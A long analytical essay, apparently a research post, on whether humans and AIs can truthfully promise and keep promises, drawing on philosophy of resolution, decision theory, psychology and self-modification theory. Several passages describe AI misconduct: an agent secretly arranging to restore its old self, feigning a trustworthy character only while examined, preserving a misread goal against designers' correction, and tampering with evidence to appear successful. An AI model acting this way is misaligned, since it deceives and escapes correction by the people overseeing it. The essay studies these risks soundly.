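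A traveller who wants the lift also wants his check to show that he will pay. Kaarel's ban on confusing oneself in order to say something false would stop him from rigging it. Someone who really changes himself alters what he will do, and his belief about it follows. Someone who confuses himself says "I will pay" with equal conviction, but he has altered only the belief.

The traveller might partly change himself and partly fool himself. Suppose he gives himself a pep talk that raises his chance of paying from 30% to 60% but leaves him certain that he will pay. To obey the ban, he would have to correct his belief and tell the driver "60%", but the correction might undo some of the increase.

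The traveller might instead talk himself into believing that God will punish him if he cheats. Kaarel finds it plausible that someone could keep even the enormous promise to aliens for that reason. If the belief made the traveller pay, "I will pay" would be true, so the ban as Kaarel words it might not apply, even if the traveller had adopted the belief on purpose and against the evidence. But his promise would last only as long as he avoided thinking clearly about it.

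The commenter had reason to doubt that this ban is easy to follow, because people usually know when they are lying but can confuse themselves only without noticing. One safeguard is to give more weight to what an outsider would predict than to how committed one feels. Kaarel did this when considering a promise to aliens, and declined to make it despite feeling able to keep it, because the outside view was less favourable.

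### Ropes, resolutions and new desires

The toxin puzzle's rules forbid hypnotists and side bets, but Parfit's driver would not care how the traveller made himself reliable, so the traveller can choose from several methods.

The oldest example of binding is Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. The rope limits what he can do without changing what he wants, and during the song he begs the crew to release him. Everyone on deck can see the rope, but the crew could untie it, so the plan depends on their ignoring him. Deposits and contracts work similarly, but they make breaking a promise expensive instead of impossible.

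A traveller with no means of binding himself can make a resolution. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat inclinations the person fears he will have later. On Holton's account, he keeps it mainly by refusing to reconsider it, though he may remind himself of it and his reasons for it. Holton compares reconsidering under temptation to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Nothing then holds the water back, whereas inspecting the bolts does no harm.

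Holton draws on experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who told children they could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or get two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see either reward were much worse at waiting than those who could see neither. Many of those who managed to wait distracted themselves by covering their eyes, singing or making up games. Holton doesn't think people can simply shut out a tempting thought, since anyone told not to think of the number two will think of it. But most people can easily avoid doing a long multiplication, because it takes many steps. In the same way, the traveller can't help noticing in town that he could keep the $1,000, but he can avoid working out whether to keep it.

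Holton also cites evidence that resolutions work far better when they specify when to act, so "I'll draw out the cash at the first machine we pass" is better than "I'll pay you in town". Holton compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use but grows stronger over time, which would support Kaarel's hope that people can train their ability to commit. However, psychologists have since had trouble reproducing the tiring effect.

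In a later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, so that the traveller intends to pay and also intends not to let temptation change his mind. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. Replacing the second intention with a desire to keep the first might avoid this problem, but *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that this fails too, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that extra reasons for holding out are not enough. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield 2010) treats resolve as a separate rational capacity, which would explain how someone could judge well what to do and still be bad at sticking to it.

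The traveller's problem also differs from a smoker's. A cigarette within reach can distort the smoker's judgement, but a selfish traveller in town is right that paying will not benefit him. Holton accepts that keeping a resolution can be mere stubbornness, as when someone resolves on a whim to go two days without water and refuses to drink despite terrible thirst. He and the philosopher Michael Bratman disagree about when a person should keep a resolution. Bratman's test is roughly whether the person would later regret giving in. The smoker probably would, but a selfish traveller who kept his $1,000 would not. Resolutions are therefore more useful to a promisor who thinks he should pay but fears he will weaken than to one who thinks paying would be pointless.

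The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as a different method in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and later carries out each step because the plan calls for it, even if he would not choose that step on its own. Unlike Holton's resolute person, he can think the matter over carefully in town and will still conclude that he should pay. He has changed how he chooses, as Gauthier recommended to the farmer, so MacIntosh's reversion problem applies to him too.

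Finally, the traveller could change what he cares about, as MacIntosh suggested for Gauthier's farmer. He would then pay the driver willingly. People come to care about new things, for instance when they become parents, but seldom at will or within the few minutes a driver is likely to wait.

| Method | What changes | Who can see it | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, deposit or contract | What the promisor can do, or what it costs him | Anyone who can inspect it | Whoever holds it releases him, or he finds a way round it |
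| Resolution | His willingness to reopen the question | Mainly the promisor | He reconsiders under temptation |
| Resolute choice | How he decides what to do | The promisor, and anyone who can follow his reasoning | He asks again which way of deciding serves him best |
| New desires | What he wants | The promisor, if he knows himself well | The desires fade, or something changes them again |

If the driver cannot tell what the traveller intends, an outside device is the only method that gives her something to inspect. The other methods can make his promise sincere without making it easier for her to believe.

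### Changing back

An agent that can rewrite itself to keep a promise might also be able to rewrite itself to break it. Suppose the traveller takes a pill in the desert that makes him someone who pays, and a chemist in town sells the antidote. If the pill changed only his habits, he still wants to keep the $1,000, so he will buy the antidote. If it made paying what he wants most, he won't, because he knows the antidote would stop him from paying. Changing its deepest aims, rather than only its habits, therefore removes an agent's reason to reverse the change.

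This protection is incomplete. A traveller could choose a pill that wears off after an hour, and a digital agent could save a copy of its old self and set a timer to restore it. In both cases the agent would sincerely want to keep its promise when making it, but would have arranged in advance to stop wanting to.

Before an agent that never lies promises something, it has to check whether it will keep the promise, not just whether it now feels like someone who will. If it has changed itself to become reliable, it must also consider whether it will undo the change. The easier that is to do, the harder it is to promise truthfully, so more power over oneself is not always an advantage. Someone who has spent ten years becoming reliable may give in to temptation, but he can't buy an antidote that reverses those years. An agent that can redesign itself in a second has to be able to predict that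 it won't do so again before it keeps the promise.

One commenter on *Honorable AI* thought it more likely that people could give an AI much greater power to modify itself than humans have, because it is digital, than that they could not give it the means honourable humans use to change themselves. The AI could use that power to change back, unless it also used it to destroy the power or give it away. If it gave the power to someone else, it would have to rely on them to refuse to change it back, as Ulysses relied on his crew to ignore him when he asked to be untied.

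An AI that grows more capable after making a promise will find new ways to change itself. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a preference for keeping deals would survive as the AI matured and modified itself, and they see no practical reason for a superintelligence to keep a deal it made when it was less capable.

There may be a selfish reason not to change back, even if nobody else would ever know. Holton discusses the psychiatrist George Ainslie's idea that a smoker can resist the next cigarette by believing that if he gives in now, he will never manage to stop. An honest traveller can reason similarly. He can say "yes" to a driver only if he believes himself, and after cheating one driver he might not believe himself again. He would then lose future lifts, just as he would if drivers remembered him, so he should pay if he is likely enough to break down again. A liar would not lose those lifts,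 because he can say "yes" without believing it.

This works only if a single failure would destroy the traveller's faith in himself. Holton points out that many smokers quit only after several attempts, so one failure need not show that the next resolution will fail. An agent that will never need to make another promise also lacks this reason to keep its word, such as, perhaps, an AI that had just gained control of everything within reach.

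TsviBT asked Kaarel whether someone with this skill could, and should, also rearrange himself to trick aliens into thinking that he would keep such promises. Kaarel replied that this would mean lying to them about what kind of person he was. In Kaarel's account, honesty determines how the agent uses its skill. An agent with the skill but not the honesty would be a particularly dangerous promisor, because it could take on a trustworthy character while someone was examining it and drop it afterwards. A promisee who learns that an agent is good at changing itself should trust it less, unless she also has good evidence that it is honest.

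### Whether being unable to bind oneself is a fault

Some agents can't change themselves in any of these ways. Decision theorists disagree about whether these agents' misfortunes show that they reason badly. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) explore this question with a puzzle called Satan's Apple in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, and Meacham (2010) adds numbers to the puzzle in *Binding and Its Consequences*.

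Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. He speeds up as he goes and finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10. No single piece can make the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. If Eve believes that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes the others, she does better to take it. She reasons this way about every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

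Eve can't save herself by planning to stop after a hundred pieces, because she will then have just as good a reason to take the next one. If she could bind herself to that plan, she would eat almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he is right to say "take it".

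They describe one form of this capacity as the ability to form a plan and cause oneself to be someone who will follow it unreflectively, which is close to the first part of Kaarel's definition. Someone who has this ability can be at fault for not using it. In another of their examples, Fred wins a large prize if he says "1" rather than "0" on infinitely many occasions. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he always says "0" and wins nothing. If he could have improved his chances by forming an intention at the start to say "1" every time, he was irrational not to form it, but otherwise he made no mistake.

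This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which says that a strange result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. In a similar case, a man has to choose between two cities, and Death is waiting in the one it predicted he would choose. If he had a coin whose result Death could not predict, he could toss it and have a 50% chance of surviving. A theory that tells people with such a coin to toss it gives them good advice, but that does not make up for giving poor advice to people without one.

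Meacham agrees that it would be unfair to blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid, but some theories avoid this one. Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent does whatever she would have wanted at the outset to bind herself to do. An Eve who follows this theory can stop at some point without binding herself or making a plan beforehand. The theory also has awkward results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar, and her best plan is to go there and not drink. The theory recommends that she go, even if she expects to drink.

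The dispute also affects a common test for irrationality, the money pump, which is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, by Bartha, Barker and Hájek, examines binding and other proposed solutions to puzzles like Eve's. It concludes that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because someone whose preferences have no obvious defect can also lose everything one step at a time.

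Whether binding helps the traveller depends largely on what it consists of. Meacham distinguishes extra options, such as a rope, from extra willpower, and points out that willpower alone would not help an agent who always follows standard decision theory. However strong Eve's will was, she would see no reason to use it to refuse the next piece. Similarly, a traveller with a strong will won't use it to pay the driver if he thinks paying is irrational.

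Suppose such a traveller wishes he could promise to pay but has no way to bind himself. On the view of Arntzenius and colleagues, he reasons well but is unlucky. On Meacham's view, his night in the desert counts against his way of deciding, because another way would have got him home. Neither view implies that he is dishonest, provided he admits he can't promise. If he says "yes" because he wrongly thinks he has bound himself, he is still honest but lacks self-knowledge.

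A traveller who followed cohesive decision theory and never lied might not need to change himself. Since he won't lie, his best plan is to say "yes" and pay, and someone who follows the theory already acts on his best plan. He would still need the willpower to do what he thought he should, which the alcoholic lacks. If he were willing to lie to a driver who couldn't read him, his best plan under the same theory would be to say "yes" and keep the money.

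### Whether people can do it

In the discussion of *Honorable AI*, Kaarel and TsviBT considered whether humans have this ability. Kaarel imagined aliens asking for the enormous promise that the plan would ask of an AI. If they only wanted someone to press a button after a year, Kaarel would promise to do it and then do it. Kaarel would not promise to do a long stretch of repetitive, unpleasant work, which would give the promisor a new chance to quit every morning instead of requiring a single act. Kaarel wondered whether there might be a way to do the job with little tedium, or whether the aliens might settle for an hour of work a day, but would still not make the promise.

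Kaarel would instead tell the aliens that it was unclear how to become someone who would do the work, and would suggest other people who might be better choices. Kaarel thought it would take at least about a year to have any chance of honestly committing to the task. Kaarel might be able to make a smaller promise right away, such as not to kill the aliens.

Kaarel might be able to make the full promise after ten years' practice, and thought that some people already could. There were probably fewer than 100,000 such people and possibly fewer than 100, although a guidebook might increase the number. If there were fewer than 100, this would slightly weaken the plan's estimate of how common suitable creatures are, which assumed at least 100. Kaarel could not name anyone who was more than 90% likely to make the promise and keep it, but expected to be able to find someone by investigating.

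TsviBT thought people could not change themselves in this way, or that it would at least be very hard, and guessed that Kaarel couldn't do a good version of it in ten years or even fifty. TsviBT also thought people shouldn't do it, since they might bind themselves to something they would later have good reason to abandon. TsviBT and Kaarel both relied mainly on their sense of what people are like. Nobody has tested either forecast, and testing Kaarel's would take ten years.

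TsviBT added that agents need to remake themselves so deeply partly because their minds are limited. A more competent agent could commit itself in a way that others could verify, as programs can when they read each other's code. This would be better when both agents can check. But a promisee who can't understand the agent's workings can't verify its commitment. If agents stop making unverifiable commitments as they become more capable, she will have no commitment from them that she can rely on.

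## Keeping a promise through lapses, growth and change

A traveller who has changed himself, checked the change and truthfully said "yes" still has to pay the driver $1,000. Whether he manages to depends on his control, meaning how reliably he carries out his intentions across varying circumstances.

A single success is weak evidence of control. A beginner who throws one dart and hits the bull's-eye has done what he meant to do, but he would probably miss with the next ten. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argue in *Intentional Action* (1994) that a success that depends too much on luck isn't intentional. In *The Shape of Agency* (2021), Joshua Shepherd argues that, roughly, an agent controls an action to the extent that its behaviour would repeatedly match its intention across a suitable range of circumstances. On this account, skill is a high degree of control over a family of actions, such as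 those involved in playing darts.

Control of this kind comes in degrees. Suppose we replay the traveller's arrival in town ten times, changing a small detail each time. The nearest cash machine might be empty, it might be pouring with rain, or the driver might have been rude to him all the way. A traveller who pays in nine of the ten replays has more control than one who pays in six, even if both intend to pay just as firmly.

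The range of circumstances in which an agent has kept its promises matters as much as how often it has kept them. A man who always repays his friends has shown control in familiar conditions, but the driver learns less from this about how he treats strangers after a night in the desert. Kaarel's AI would have kept its earlier promises inside a simulated world, and almost everything it met after its release would be new.

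### How a sincere promisor can fail

A traveller who means his promise can still let the driver down in at least four ways:

- **Forgetting or weakness.** He falls asleep in the car, wakes up in town and wanders off, or he remembers the fare and can't bring himself to pay it.
- **Lack of skill.** He types the wrong code three times and the machine keeps his card.
- **Changed values.** On the way he comes to believe that nobody should charge for helping a stranger.
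- **Misreading the promise.** She meant American dollars, and he proudly hands her 1,000 Hong Kong dollars, worth about $130.

The driver loses money in each case, but the remedies differ. A reminder helps a traveller who has forgotten to pay, but not one who now thinks paying is wrong. The traveller who paid in Hong Kong dollars is the hardest to catch by questioning, because he believes he has kept his word and will honestly say so.

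Kaarel's bargain would be easy to misread, because the AI would have to decide what counts as a general AI and what counts as disturbing human life. Kaarel expects any precise wording people wrote to be stupid, and worries that the AI might fill in the details of a vague one wrongly. A promise to destroy all computers would leave less doubt about which machines to destroy. But if someone then built a computer out of living cells, the AI would have to interpret its promise again.

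### From intention to action

Psychologists have measured how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions change. Comparing what people intend with what they later do isn't enough to measure this. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that an intention can predict behaviour well even if strengthening it would change behaviour only a little. For example, many people who intend to exercise already do.

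Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that the treatments changed intentions with an effect size (*d*) of 0.66 and behaviour with one of 0.36. Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ.

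If half of the untreated people did what the researchers were hoping for, an effect of 0.36 would mean that about 64% of the treated people did. Had behaviour changed as much as intentions, the figure would have been about 75%. (These conversions assume that individual differences follow a bell curve.)

Stronger intentions may not explain all of that improvement. In 15 other experiments, the treatment hardly affected intentions (0.07), but behaviour still changed by 0.20. However, treatments that strengthened intentions more also tended to change behaviour more. Later reviews found a similar gap between the effects on intentions and on behaviour. In 25 experiments on diet and exercise, the effects were 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour, and in 11 on exercise alone they were 0.45 and 0.15.

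These figures suggest that a promisee who gets someone to mean a promise more firmly should expect that person's behavior to improve less than their intention. They don't measure how often sincere promisors fail, because many participants were forming intentions about their own health and had promised nobody anything, and a treatment might have turned a weak intention into a moderate one.

How long someone has held an intention seems to matter more. Conner and Norman describe one study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people whose intentions kept shifting, where 1 would be a perfect match. In another, stable intentions to eat healthily predicted changes in diet six years later. A traveller who decides to be honest only when a car finally appears has just formed that intention.

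Intentions also predict behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal takes more effort when money and time are short. Two travellers with equally good intentions may therefore differ in how much control they have over acting on them, because one lives next to a bank.

### Planning when to act

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, names a situation and what to do in it, as in "If we pass a cash machine, I will ask you to stop". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan strongly links the situation to the response, so that meeting the situation prompts the act.

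The evidence Holton relied on made such plans look very effective. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that found an average effect of 0.65. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who act from 50% to about 74%.

Newer estimates are smaller. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a 2024 analysis of 642 tests by Paschal Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Peter Gollwitzer found an average effect of 0.36 overall and 0.27 on behaviour. The effect on behaviour would raise a rate of 50% to about 61%. One correction for bias in the evidence reduced the overall effect to 0.15, which would raise 50% to about 56%. The most recent analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, covers 42 studies with nearly 13,000 children and finds a small-to-medium effect.

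Two field studies show how much the setting matters. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked registered Democrats whether they would vote, at what time, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people on the call list and 42.9% among those who were not called, though many people on the list never answered the phone. In a small study at a rural English medical practice, researchers asked some women to write down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening. Within three months, 92% of them had attended, compared with 69% of the others. Women in both groups already wanted to attend, just as a sincere promisor already wants to keep the promise.

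Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, ask what kind of planning could make people both flexible and tenacious. A promisor needs to be both. For example, a traveller who has planned to use the first machine needs another plan if it is empty. If-then plans mainly help with forgetting and failing to get started. They don't protect against changed values, and they make a traveller who has misread his promise more likely to carry out the wrong plan.

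### A thousand years without a lapse

Most of these studies followed people for months or a few years. Kaarel's AI would have to keep its promise for 1,000 years, and if it thought a thousand times faster than people do, it would experience that time as a million years.

If the chance of a lapse is *h* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A yearly risk of 0.1% leaves only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a promisor needs a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

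| Yearly risk of a lapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | Practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | Practically certain | 99.99% | 90% |

Nobody could confirm the lowest of these risks by watching one promisor. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below one in ten million, observers would need to see about 30 million years without a lapse. They could do this by watching 30,000 promisors for 1,000 years each, but only if all of them were alike.

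Assuming a constant risk of lapsing may be too pessimistic, because keeping a promise can become a habit. If the risk is 5% in the first year and halves every year, the promisor has about a 90% chance of never lapsing. An average risk can also mislead. Suppose half of all promisors never lapse and the other half have a yearly risk of 0.2%. The average risk starts at 0.1% but falls as the unreliable promisors lapse, so 57% of all promisors last 1,000 years.

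Some lapses can also be repaired. A traveller who forgets to pay the driver but posts the money the next morning has done him little harm. If a promisor with a 0.1% risk of lapsing each year repaired 99% of its lapses in time, its chance of going 1,000 years without an unrepaired lapse would rise from 37% to 99%. Kaarel's AI would have less opportunity to repair its lapses, since a single dangerous AI that it overlooked might become too powerful to stop.

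### Several conditions at once

Lasting is only one of the things that have to go right. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that a promisor who says "yes" means it with probability 0.95. If he means it, the chance that he has really changed himself into someone who will do it is 0.8. If he has, the chance that the change lasts until the promise falls due is 0.9, and if it lasts, the chance that he then performs the task successfully is also 0.9. The chance that he keeps his promise is

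0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62.

Each figure applies only if the earlier conditions hold, which matters because the conditions may be related. Someone who means his promise may also work harder at changing himself, so the share of all people who succeed in changing themselves would be the wrong number to use.

A promisee who learned to detect every lie would raise the first figure to 1, but the total would rise only to about 0.65. If instead the promisor's ability to change himself rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the total would rise more, to 0.69.

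Whether 62% is good enough depends on what the promisee risks. For a $100 fare, a driver whose trip costs $20 would make $42 on average by carrying this traveller. If the trip cost her $90, she would lose $28 on average, even though he is very probably sincere.

### Growing without losing the promise

Kaarel's AI would have to become more capable to carry out its task, and that change could lead it to abandon its promise. Kaarel thinks that if someone gave a random person many options for rapid self-improvement, they would probably make terrible mistakes. They might lose their old character along with their commitment to the promise, and come to see their friends and family roughly as they used to see ants. Kaarel thinks this is plausibly true even of the cleverest person in 10,000, if that person starts without advice or warnings.

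Kaarel nevertheless believes that a careful mind near the top of the human range could avoid this, at least for a good stretch of growth. An AI could test changes on copies of itself before changing itself, although making copies brings its own dangers. Kaarel also argues that the AI would have a much easier problem than people trying to build a benevolent AI from nothing, because it would already want to keep the promise and would only have to preserve that desire. The comparison is reasonable, but building a benevolent AI from nothing is nearly impossible, so the AI's task could be much easier and still be very hard.

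Kaarel suspects that honourable creatures are usually social and may need others of their kind to stay sane and keep their character, so people might have to ask a whole community to promise. The risk would then depend heavily on how many members it took to break the promise. If any one of 100 members could break it alone, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be nearly 10%. If it took a majority, the other members could restrain a few who lapsed, but the promise could still fail if everyone's values changed. Kaarel thinks a promise would be much harder to keep if a small group had to found a community and hand the promise down through many generations.

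### When an agent preserves its goals

A selfish traveller would buy the antidote to a pill that had changed only his habits, but he would not buy it if the pill had made paying the thing he wanted most. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalise this reasoning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, the agent in their model chooses both an act and the policy or goal it will follow at the next step. How it uses this ability depends on how it evaluates the future.

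For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal. If it judges each future by the goal it will have then, it does best to adopt a goal that counts every position as a win. If it judges by its present goal but doesn't realise that a rewrite would change how it plays, it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. If it judges by its present goal and foresees how its future self would play, it leaves the bug alone, because a program that counts every position as a win will lose more games.

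Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of this last type, if it starts out choosing perfectly, will adopt only policies that serve its original goal equally well in every situation it actually reaches. This is encouraging for a promisor whose deepest aim is to keep the promise, but the result holds for any goal. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will also preserve that goal, and will break any promise that conflicts with it. An agent that has misread its promise will preserve the misreading, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it would resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

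The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. The chess program might keep its goal but alter the board so that it appears to be winning.

### Small errors of choice

Real agents don't choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) worked out how much difference this makes. Their agent can gain up to 1 unit of value at each step and discounts value by a factor of *γ* for each step of delay, so it can expect at most 1/(1 − *γ*) in total. They assume that, judged from the start, its imperfect choices lose it no more than a small amount *ε* of value.

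A loss of *δ* at step *t* counts as only *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*δ* at the start. The agent can therefore make a change that will cost its future self as much as

*ε*/*γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>,

up to everything there is to lose, and still be within its margin of error. This quantity grows exponentially. With *γ* = 0.99, the most the agent can expect is 100. If *ε* is 0.01, one ten-thousandth of that, the possible loss is 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500 and the full 100 after about 920. If each step lasted a year, an agent that began almost perfectly could in the worst case have become useless before its 1,000 years were up.

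A more patient agent, with *γ* = 0.999 and the same error of one ten-thousandth of the maximum, could lose everything only after about 9,200 steps. A promisor should therefore not treat the later years of a promise as if they hardly counted.

By contrast, Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs does not get worse as it modifies itself, because it never makes a change it judges harmful. The initial loss can still be large. With *γ* = 0.99, an agent whose goal is off by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 2 out of 100. But if its beliefs about what will happen next are off by up to one percentage point at each step, the worst-case loss is between half of the total and nearly all of it.

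These are worst cases, which assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that it has no explicit knowledge of its own error rate. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason accurately about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to modify itself. Kaarel's hope for a careful AI depends largely on the answer.

### Trusting a successor

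An agent that rewrites itself has to trust the reasoning of the agent it will become. In the simplest mathematical model, the agent takes an action only after proving that the action is acceptable, and it wants its successor to follow the same rule. It can't check all of its successor's actions in advance, because the successor may be smarter and face situations the original agent hasn't foreseen. It would instead like to argue that the successor will act only on proofs and that whatever the successor proves will be true. *Tiling Agents* describes this kind of trust between an agent and the later versions that repeat its pattern, like tiles on a floor.

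Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) that this argument runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. In any system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, if one can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true", then one can prove the statement itself. An agent that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

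The agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker set of axioms than its own. But each successor must do the same, so with ten levels of axioms the chain ends after ten successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions but no fully satisfactory one.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note Stuart Armstrong's observation that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. They sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties, including agents that follow any of several versions of updateless decision theory.

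Probabilistic trust weakens with each rewrite because the risks accumulate. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the promise, the chance that it survives 100 rewrites is about 37%. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the risk of losing the promise in each one would have to be about one in ten billion. So an agent that takes its promise seriously has a good reason to rewrite itself rarely.

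### Promises within one's control

An agent that knows its control is limited can offer something other than a plain "yes".

An agent can promise to try. Kaarel would accept an AI's promise to do its very best, as long as it told people if it thought it couldn't do the job. In the invented example, the chance that the promisor tries is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%, and he succeeds in 90% of those cases. If he behaves as he would after a full promise, the promisee still has a 62% chance of getting what she wants. The weaker wording harms her only if it makes him try less. If he then succeeded in only 80% of the cases where he tried, her chance would drop to 55%. The weaker wording also benefits her, because she learns from it that she should have a second plan.

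It can also promise less, and a smaller promise can be worth more if it is more likely to be kept. A driver can expect $500 from a traveller who is 50% likely to pay $1,000, and $540 from one who is 90% likely to pay $600. Instead of promising to save the imaginary aliens, Kaarel considered promising only to spend some time on self-chosen intellectual problems somewhat related to their situation. People might similarly keep an AI confined and ask it to do research that would help them ban dangerous AIs. This would demand much less self-control from the AI, but the AI would have to trust people to pay it. A smaller promise does not help a promisee who needs the whole task done.

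An agent could promise to limit its own growth until the task is finished. If a promise has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 95% chance of surviving five. Kaarel thinks a very able human mind that ran 100 times faster and could copy itself might get AI banned within about a year, without changing itself in any stranger way. TsviBT replied that this plan depends even more on building an AI of specifically human ability, which may be extremely difficult. The limit also couldn't protect the whole bargain, because the AI would be free to grow again after 1,000 years, while its promise to leave half of the universe to humanity has no end date.

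Finally, the agent can decline to make a promise. If the 62% traveller declines, a driver whose trip costs $90 saves $28 on average and can offer the seat to someone more reliable. Refusals also make an agent's later promises more informative, because they show that it doesn't agree to everything. But the candidates who know themselves best may refuse while overconfident ones accept. Examiners should therefore be wary of a candidate who has never declined to make a promise because it was too hard.

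Whether a promisor deserves blame for failing depends partly on what he did beforehand. A traveller who breaks a promise because a machine keeps his card has done nothing wrong if he had every reason to think the card would work. Someone who knows he forgets things and sets no reminder is responsible for forgetting. Someone who misread the terms is more to blame if he could easily have asked. An agent that loses its promise by rebuilding its mind in a hurry may no longer care about the promise, but it cared when it chose to hurry and can be at fault for that choice.

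Kaarel suggests telling the AI in advance that people won't blame it for failing if it acts throughout as though it had made the full promise. This could persuade a conscientious agent to accept a task it would otherwise refuse for fear of failing. But it would also give a dishonest agent an excuse, just as promising only to try gives one to a reluctant traveller.
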